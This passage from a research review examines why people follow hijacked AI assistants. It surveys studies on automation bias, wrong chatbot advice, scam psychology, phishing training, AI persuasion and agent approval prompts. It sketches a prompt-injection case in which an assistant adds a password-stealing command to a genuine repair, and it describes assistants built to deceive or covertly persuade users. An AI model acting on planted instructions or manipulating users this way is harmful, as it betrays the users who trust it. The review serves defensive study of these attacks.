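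People resisted more when they could judge the advice for themselves. Most could see why a laptop holding customers' details should lock its screen, and only one person accepted the advice to turn the lock off. Most people trusted the chatbot's advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is also wrong but sounds like extra protection. People also trusted the chatbot more when its directions for finding a setting worked. A hijacked assistant could exploit this by giving accurate directions to a harmful setting.

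The study probably overstates how often people would comply elsewhere. The written tasks told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, the laptop was a simulation, and participants couldn't check anything online. An employee at home could search the web or phone a colleague, and would have more to lose. The 53% figure is also very uncertain because the study had only 15 participants.

### Automation bias

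Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking automation bias. It can make people do something wrong because the system recommended it, as the participant who opened the firewall did. It can also make them overlook a problem because the system didn't mention it, as when a user relies on a hijacked assistant's summary that leaves out a warning in the original document.

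In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot's directions during a staged fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a guide robot to a meeting room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteers had come in through.

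The volunteers followed the robot no matter how badly it had performed earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suspected that volunteers under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. Volunteers may also have trusted the university not to lead them into danger. In earlier screen-based simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes, so the same failures can affect trust very differently in different settings.

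### Following wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask ChatGPT for help with each puzzle, and the researchers set it up to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, about half the time.

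In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people who asked for help followed a wrong answer 79.8% of the time and a right one 92.7% of the time. But they asked about only 52.8% of the puzzles for which the chatbot would give a wrong answer, so they followed it on about 42% of those puzzles:

P(follow) = P(ask) × P(follow | ask) = 0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 0.42

Even the 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. People without access to the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong answer and 71.0% when it was set to give the right one. The wrong advice therefore lowered the share of puzzles solved by about 14 percentage points, a smaller effect than the 79.8% might suggest. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half its answers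 were wrong.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but no more likely to follow a wrong answer (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it). This is weak evidence against the idea that time pressure explained why people followed the robot, though a timer on a puzzle is much milder pressure than a fire alarm. In the third experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0%.

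Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested money alone. Its 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a model that got nearly all of these questions wrong.

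In the first of five experiments, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask for it declined 6%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically. In one experiment, access to advice also raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, people asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right, still well below the share people got right without AI.

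Saying "I don't know" is a useful habit when an assistant has been hijacked, because a user who is unsure about a request can stop and ask someone else. These experiments suggest that having a ready answer makes people less likely to stop. But a wrong answer about a film does almost no harm, and people might hesitate more before installing a program.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied feedback that did not involve money. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer.

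People couldn't tell from the conversations alone which assistant was reliable. An assistant that had always been right persuaded 38% of people, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the first assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the second 21%.

Even with feedback, people were easier to persuade about things they were unsure of. The last question in the first experiment was one the participant had felt little confidence about. Even after giving four wrong answers in a row, the assistant persuaded 61% of people on that question, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance.

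Someone using a hijacked assistant seldom gets such clear feedback. An accountant who types a login code into a fake portal may see an error message or be sent on to a real page, and learn nothing about the assistant. People also found it hard to tell deception from error. Jones and colleagues asked participants whether the always-wrong assistant had made mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and they rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. This matters because a user who suspects a mistake may just ask the assistant to try again.

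### People who don't follow the advice

Research on computer advice has found both too much trust and too little. Algorithm aversion means relying on a computer's advice less than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight than advice from a person. Jones and colleagues found some support for algorithm appreciation. In their last experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, though the human advisers were other participants, not experts.

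But many people hardly use the advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants asked the chatbot for help once or never. The chatbot's wrong answers barely affected them, but they also missed the benefit of its right ones. Without a time limit, they solved 51.5% of the puzzles, while more frequent users solved 80.0% of the puzzles the chatbot answered correctly.

Some people also refuse advice for reasons unrelated to security. One developer in Oh and colleagues' study rejected the poisoned code in two tasks because they doubted it would work, and said they would otherwise have been happy to use it. Another avoided the tool in the last task to think of their own solution first, and wrote secure code. In Lit and colleagues' study, one person mostly ignored the harmful antivirus advice because they disliked the brands it recommended.

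People can also distrust an honest assistant. While Lit and colleagues' chatbot was still giving good advice, it correctly told one participant that the firewall's default settings were fine for most people. The participant found this unhelpful because it gave them nothing to do. Making people more suspicious in general might therefore lead them to reject good advice without protecting them much from bad advice. The people who most reliably resisted bad advice knew something about the subject or had settled on an answer before they asked.

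### Which acts researchers have measured

These experiments directly measured how often people disclosed personal details, but not passwords or login codes. An attacker may also want clicks or commands, but none of the experiments counted how many people clicked a malicious link in an assistant's answer or pasted a command into their own computer because an assistant told them to. The closest evidence on commands comes from laboratory studies in which people accepted insecure code or changed security settings.

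The rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because some are shares of people and others are shares of tasks or suggestions. The table includes the experiments on persuasion and manipulation described earlier because they also recorded what people chose.

| Study | What people had to do | Was the system malicious? | Outcome measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Chat about any topic | Yes, by design | Disclosed some personal information | Over 90% of people, compared with 24% on a web form |
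| Oh and colleagues, chat-style tool | Write three short programs | Yes, a poisoned model | Accepted the attacker's code | 70% to 90%, depending on the flaw |
| Oh and colleagues, completion tool | Write three short programs | Yes, a poisoned model | Accepted the attacker's code | 30% to 40%, depending on the flaw |
| Ryu and colleagues | Complete two programming tasks | Yes, altered settings or a browser extension | Submitted or missed both flaws | 17 of 21 people |
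| Lit and colleagues | Set up security on a test laptop | Yes, a model trained to give bad advice | Completed a task by following harmful advice | 16 of 30 tasks |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Plan a trip and research a presentation | Yes, scripted manipulation | Followed a manipulative suggestion | 71.7% without warnings |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choose an e-book | Yes, secret sponsorship by the operator | Chose a sponsored book | 61.2%, compared with 26.8% without persuasion |
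| Shaw and Nave | Solve puzzles | No attacker, but deliberately wrong answers | Followed a wrong answer after asking for help | 79.8%, or 57.7% in a later experiment with pay and feedback |
| Jones and colleagues | Answer science and logic questions | Yes, told to argue for false answers | Adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been wrong | 48%, or 21% with feedback |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Answer questions about films | No attacker, but mostly wrong answers | Declined to answer | 6%, compared with 36% without AI |
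| Robinette and colleagues | Leave a building during a staged fire | No, but it seemed unreliable | Followed the robot | Everyone, unless it made obvious mistakes during the emergency |

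## What does research on social engineering say about why people comply?

Trust alone does not explain why people comply, since some participants in Lit and colleagues' study followed a chatbot they distrusted. Research on fraud and persuasion offers other explanations. Most of it concerns strangers, who must get the victim's attention and earn enough trust to ask for something. A hijacked assistant already has the user's attention and usually some trust.

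### What con artists know about their victims

The psychologist Robert Cialdini drew up the best-known list of reasons people agree to requests. *Exploiting Large Language Models (LLMs) through Deception Techniques and Persuasion Principles* (Singh, Abri and Namin, 2023) lists his six principles and tries them on chatbots. People tend to return favours (reciprocation), act in line with what they have already said or done (consistency), and copy those around them (social proof). They agree more readily with people they like (likeability) and with people who seem to be in charge (authority), and they want things more when supplies are running out (scarcity).

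Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, worked from actual frauds. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Paul Wilson performed scams on the BBC television programme *The Real Hustle*. Wilson and two colleagues tried known tricks on members of the public, filmed them with hidden cameras and then gave the money back. From several hundred of these scams, Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles, which they also published in a shorter article in 2011:

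- Distraction: people who are absorbed in what they want miss what else is going on.
- Social compliance: people learn not to question authority.
- Herd: people relax when everyone around them seems to be taking the same risk.
- Dishonesty: victims who have done something wrong themselves are reluctant to ask for help.
- Deception: people accept things and strangers as what they appear to be.
- Need and greed: anyone who knows what a person wants can steer them.
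- Time: people under time pressure reason less.

Stajano and Wilson match three of these principles with ones on Cialdini's list: herd with social proof, social compliance with authority, and time with scarcity.

They acknowledge that a television programme is not a controlled experiment. The programme also favoured scams that worked. When one woman refused to give her details to a fake recruitment agency, the producer left her out of the episode. The cases are good evidence of how scams work but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

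Two of the scams resemble what a hijacked assistant can do. In one, a woman posing as a courier arrives at a small shop while the manager is out, and gets the manager on the phone. The manager agrees to take the parcel and hangs up. The woman keeps talking into the dead phone as if the manager were also agreeing to a £60 delivery charge, and the shop worker pays it from the till. Similarly, a hijacked assistant can add one false step to a task the user did request.

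In the other, a man posing as a police officer gives a barman a pen for detecting forged banknotes. The pen is an ordinary green marker, and the barman expects a genuine note to show green. An accomplice then brings in three forged £20 notes, which the barman carefully checks and accepts. Someone who asks a hijacked assistant whether an email is safe is also relying on a check that the attacker controls.

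### What a hijacked assistant already has

The table applies both lists to a hijacked assistant, along with the false problem that many scams start with.

| Mechanism | How a stranger gets it | Does a hijacked assistant already have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Poses as a bank or the police | Yes, to some extent, because the user came to it for help |
| Reciprocation and liking | Does a favour or is charming | Yes, if it has been useful before |
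| Consistency | Gets the victim to agree to something small first | Yes, because the user has already started the task |
| Distraction | Stages a diversion | Yes, the user's own task |
| Knowledge of what the victim wants | Guesses or investigates | Yes, the user has explained it |
| A convincing appearance | Wears a uniform or copies a website | Yes, it is the real product |
| Social proof | Brings accomplices who pose as customers | No, it has to claim that other users did the same |
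| Urgency | Sets a deadline | No, unless the user is already in a hurry |
| A problem to solve | Invents one | Only if the user has brought a real one |
| The victim's own dishonesty | Tempts the victim to break a rule | Rarely, though some users ask for things they would want to hide |

Strangers have to work for these advantages. In one covert field experiment, researchers ran 34 AI-controlled accounts in an online discussion forum for four months. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the more than 1,500 comments these accounts posted and reports that forum members objected especially to the false identities, such as claims of professional authority or personal trauma. Users have reason to listen to an assistant even if it makes no such claims.

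People may also argue less with an AI than with another person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and were more likely to be persuaded. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI has no real opinion or can't change the one it has, so they saw little point in arguing. The topic was harmless, though, and a user who doubts a command can ignore it without arguing.

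Privacy also helps the attacker. A 2009 study published by Britain's Office of Fair Trading found that scam victims often avoid telling family or friends that they are responding to an offer. A chat with an assistant is usually private, so nobody else is likely to see the request and question it.

A hijacked assistant may reveal that it has been compromised if it has to create urgency or invent a problem, as in the fake security alerts from Gemini and Copilot. The attacker can avoid doing either if the user already has a problem to exploit.

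### Quick habits and careful thought

Psychologists distinguish quick, habitual decisions from slower ones in which people weigh reasons. Stajano and Wilson cite Herbert Simon's argument that people usually settle for a good enough option. They also cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on rules of thumb, which are fast but sometimes wrong. Time pressure makes people rely more on these rules and on their feelings. The Office of Fair Trading found that many scams use excitement or fear to provoke a "gut reaction".

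But people also decide quickly when they are calm and a situation looks familiar. In another of the televised scams, the hustlers put a sign on a warehouse door saying the door was broken and giving a number to call. A delivery driver called it, and two men dressed as warehouse workers came out with a trolley and took £10,000 worth of televisions. Nobody frightened or hurried the driver. Stajano and Wilson write that as long as the hustlers fit the scene, the victim "simply goes through the normal motions". They say the same happens with a copy of a familiar website.

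A hijacked assistant can probably rely more on its users' habits than on alarming them. Users have followed its instructions many times without trouble, and a harmful instruction can have the same format as the others. This would also fit Shaw and Nave's finding that a time limit did not make people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

Careful thought helps only if people think about the right thing. In Las Vegas, Wilson posed as a parking attendant, but a driver refused to hand over his car because someone had robbed him that way before. Wilson complimented the car and suggested that the driver park it himself in front of the restaurant, where he could keep an eye on it. The driver did, then gave Wilson the keys when asked. While thinking about who should park the car, he had forgotten about who would hold the keys. A programmer can make the same mistake by carefully testing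 whether an assistant's code works without checking what else it does.

### A repair request without the usual signs

Suppose an accounting program stops opening after an update, and its user asks an assistant for help. The assistant searches the web and reads a forum post where an attacker has hidden instructions. The assistant correctly explains that the update damaged a settings file and tells the user how to restore it. Then it adds, "Run this command to finish the repair you asked for." The command installs a program that steals saved passwords.

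The usual advice about phishing is to beware of unknown senders and unexpected contact. Neither sign is present when an assistant has been hijacked, because the user opened the real assistant and asked it for help.

The request also matches what the user is doing. This user has a real fault and has just described it, whereas a phishing email about a parcel may reach someone who hasn't ordered anything, and a ClickFix page has to invent a fault. The assistant doesn't need to threaten or rush someone who already wants the program to open. The word "finish" also helps, because it presents the command as the last part of a job the user has already agreed to, an appeal to Cialdini's principle of consistency.

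The command itself is still suspicious, since it may download something from an unfamiliar address or ask for the computer's password. But some legitimate repairs do this too, and a person who needed help with a settings file may not be able to tell the difference. The most useful clue may be whether the program already opens, because if it does, there is nothing left to repair.

The example is unusually favorable to an attacker, who has to get text in front of the assistant just when a user has a suitable problem. Many hijacked answers will fit the user's task less well. A request for a bank password during the same repair would still involve no unknown sender or unexpected contact, but it wouldn't match what the user was doing.

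### What large trials of phishing training found

Employers commonly teach staff to recognise the signs of phishing. This training has had disappointing results even for ordinary email, where the signs are often present.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In each of eight months in 2023, the hospital sent every employee one of ten simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test. The hospital randomly divided employees into five groups. In four groups, people who failed saw a training page. The page was either general or about the email they had just received, and it was either a fixed text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, people who failed saw only an error message.

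On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. People who had just taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course failed about as often as those who had taken it long before.

One reason is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may be partly because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. But Ho and colleagues found no such benefit for people who completed the fixed text, which is some evidence that the exercise itself helped.

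Ho and colleagues describe an earlier 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which trained staff failed phishing tests more often than untrained staff. In a smaller earlier trial by Caputo and colleagues, training made no significant difference. Lain and colleagues later found a small benefit from training, but it was no larger than the benefit of emails that only warned staff of the consequences of failing again. A reminder that phishing exists may therefore matter more than learning its signs. If so, a reminder about hijacked assistants might help a little, but a lesson on checking the sender's address would not.

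The choice of email mattered much more than the training:

| Subject of the simulated email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

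The two account warnings did far worse than the other emails, although they are among the most familiar kinds of phishing. The two most successful emails were about ordinary matters at work. This fits the idea that people are less careful when a message looks routine, but the pattern isn't perfect, since the email about benefits did much worse than the one about vacations. Researchers who made Gemini and Copilot display account warnings may have chosen the least effective message, but a warning might be more convincing in an assistant's answer than in an email.

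Repeated attempts also caught more employees. In the first month, 9.7% clicked, and by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. Most people who avoid one attack can therefore still fall for a later one, which matters if a hijacked assistant can keep trying. However, the trial counted only clicks, and some people who clicked might have stopped before entering a password or downloading a file.

### How persuasive AI has become

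Current models are also better than people at arguing in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to change their minds, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to.

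The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

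The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants mostly could not tell when a partner was giving them false information.

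In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI, to a canvasser whose company had raised money for Save the Children, or to a chatbot about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A test with a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months found no remaining effect on donations. Fading matters much less to an attacker who wants a password than to a political campaign, because the user only has to stay persuaded for a minute.

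In one experiment, covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. One secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two were ordinary chatbots, but users of one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

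Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world at all. The eight-week result is a reason to doubt that a hidden instruction could easily change what a hijacked assistant's users believe about a subject they seldom discuss.

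### Opinions, donations and commands

Covert attacks through an assistant may work more often than this result suggests. The covert chatbot had to change a view that its users already held. In the repair example, the user already wants the program to work and believes that following instructions will fix it, so the assistant doesn't have to change the user's mind.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. The policy experiments are mostly about persuasion, though some of the claims were false. The repair command is deception about what an action does, and a person can fall for it without changing their mind about anything.

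Even without deception, changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which meant entering their name and email address on another website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

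The effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. A user who has asked for a repair is more like a supporter who hasn't yet signed. Strategy made fairly little difference to signing, with effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The researchers suggest that the hard part may be getting people into a conversation, but a hijacked assistant is already talking with its user.

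A donation experiment can't tell us how many people would run the command, or even whether it would be more or fewer than complied in the experiment. Signing a petition takes little effort, and participants knew what they were signing and were being paid to take part. Pasting a command takes more confidence, and some users won't do it because they have heard that it is dangerous or don't know how. On the other hand, someone who gives up part of a £1 bonus can see exactly how much they are losing, while the harm from the command is hidden.

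When a request fits the task, the best guide to how often users will comply is probably how often they follow the same assistant's honest instructions. Persuasive skill should matter more when the request is out of place, as with the bank password, or when the user hesitates. If a user asks "Is this command safe?", the assistant can immediately reply with a page of technical reasons. The policy experiments suggest that such an answer could convince the user even if many of the reasons were false.

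## Does asking the user to approve each action protect the user?

In the repair example, the user has to copy the command and run it. An agent with access to the user's computer could run it directly, but many agents must first ask for permission through an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval prompts in 15.

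An approval prompt gives the user a chance to stop a hijacked agent. But the agent can do the harm as soon as the user clicks "yes", so an attacker who can't get around the prompt may still succeed by getting the user to approve the action.

### How approval prompts work

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a command. The software around the model checks the step against its rules, then carries it out, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. After carrying out a step, the software returns the result to the model.

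Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules that six coding agents applied to their own tools for reading and editing files:

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Goes ahead | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| Cursor | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
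| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
| OpenCode | Goes ahead | Asks |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

Commands are harder to sort because a single command can do almost anything. Most of these products compare the command's text with a list of patterns. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code asked before most commands but ran a few safe ones without asking, such as one that only displays a file.

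Developers can also base approval rules on the risk of each action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. An agent may edit the user's project files without asking. It must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

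Browser agents usually ask the user before taking steps that commit them to something. In tests reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's agent paused before accepting terms of service. Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, also paused before creating an account or sharing a location.

The user typically sees the proposed action and can refuse it, allow it once, or allow similar actions for the rest of the session or permanently. Some products also accept rules that forbid certain actions. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex displayed a dense script and offered to stop asking for approval of the editing command in it. Accepting the offer would also allow the same kind of edit to other files.

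### Why ask the user?

The best argument for approval prompts is that only the user knows what they want. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" hasn't said whether it may also change a shared database. Wang, Li and Tian point out that even a perfect model can't recover information the user left out. They add that if a second model checks the first, an attacker may be able to fool both. But a user's refusal can block an action even when the attacker fully controls the agent.

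Wang, Li and Tian also cited current practice as support, since none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That support has weakened because Anthropic began replacing most approval prompts with automated checks for many of its customers in August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval prompt stops a harmful action only if the user pays attention to it, the prompt accurately describes what the action will do, and the user can judge whether that is acceptable. If each condition held four times out of five, independently of the others, prompts would stop only about half of harmful actions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

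### How closely people read the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, whose earlier articles reported 93%. Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

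Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence about whether users pay attention to approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. The alerts in HAT-Lab appeared only when something was suspicious, whereas these testers had seen a long run of prompts that needed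 no action.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was explaining why it would replace the prompts. Still, people guarding their own files would have to do several times better to catch even half of the commands.

Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something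 every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. An attacker's request might therefore get more attention than a typical one, unless it fits the task. Salerno and colleagues relied on people's own accounts and did not watch them make decisions.

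Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also see more prompts.

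### What the prompts leave out

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. The agent had done confirmed harm in 158 cases, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or flaws that could lead to harm. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given the user enough information, with some reports involving both.

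These counts can't be used to estimate how often approval prompts fail, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. Users also don't bear most of the blame in these reports. Weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 of them. Instructions planted by attackers contributed to only 21, so the study mostly concerns agents' own mistakes.

The uninformative prompts usually showed a command rather than its effect. For example, a developer may see a request to run a project's setup script. The command is short and familiar, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Similarly, when an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, the prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the package reads the user's login key and changes the command-line settings. The agent may not have detected this either, so asking it for an explanation wouldn't necessarily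 help.

With a hijacked agent, an attacker may also influence what the approval prompt says.

An approval prompt doesn't protect the user if the software acts before the user answers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let a project's code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

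### Clear requests that people still approve

Developers can read most of the commands they are asked to approve, but Anthropic argues that people who use agents for office work shouldn't have to judge a line of code that deletes files. An experiment suggests that describing actions in plain language solves only part of this problem.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Yan described every action in plain language, including the recipient, the amount or the data involved.

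One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had already approved eight actions, and people decided on the other ten. People in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How permission worked | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the user saw a prompt |
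|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model cleared some actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The user wrote rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who saw a clear description of every action still approved 40% of those they hadn't asked for. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

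The second group's results are the most discouraging because the model correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, who still approved nearly half of them. Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions here, though 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Nobody was attacking them, and an attacker could choose a request that looks more useful than a lounge pass.

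### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Tang and colleagues studied how people supervise an AI agent on websites designed to mislead users. They built 16 web tasks, each with a different dark pattern, a design that steers people towards something they may not want. One page had a pre-ticked box for sharing data, and another used a confusingly worded question. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent, Operator, on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed.

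Supervision often helped. The share of people who avoided the pre-ticked box was 33.3% when they worked alone and 80.0% when they supervised. For the confusing question, it was 45.5% alone and 81.8% when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. When a page falsely implied that the user had to register, 40.0% of people avoided registering when alone and 25.0% when supervising. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

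People often avoided the manipulation by stopping when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, though they did not necessarily know what was wrong. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent chose, including one who said, "I did not even see other ones".

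Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. Rare prompts at important moments may work better than the constant prompts in coding agents. But participants lost nothing by skipping a recorded task, and some of the improvement probably came from Operator itself, which Tang and colleagues chose because it performed best without supervision.

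### Reducing the number of decisions

Researchers have proposed many other ways to handle permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 of these proposals and compares them with five commercial agents. It finds large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, especially between the proposals and the products.

One option is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic says this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but gives no figures on whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Zhong and colleagues also counted 41 reports in which a sandbox was a poor fit, either blocking legitimate work or leaving the agent free to damage files or leak credentials within its reach. When a sandbox blocks a command, some products ask to run it outside the sandbox, and repeated requests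 push users to turn the sandbox off.

Anthropic instead runs the code of its office agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared. This boundary doesn't depend on the user understanding a command, but a hijacked agent could still damage the files in those folders.

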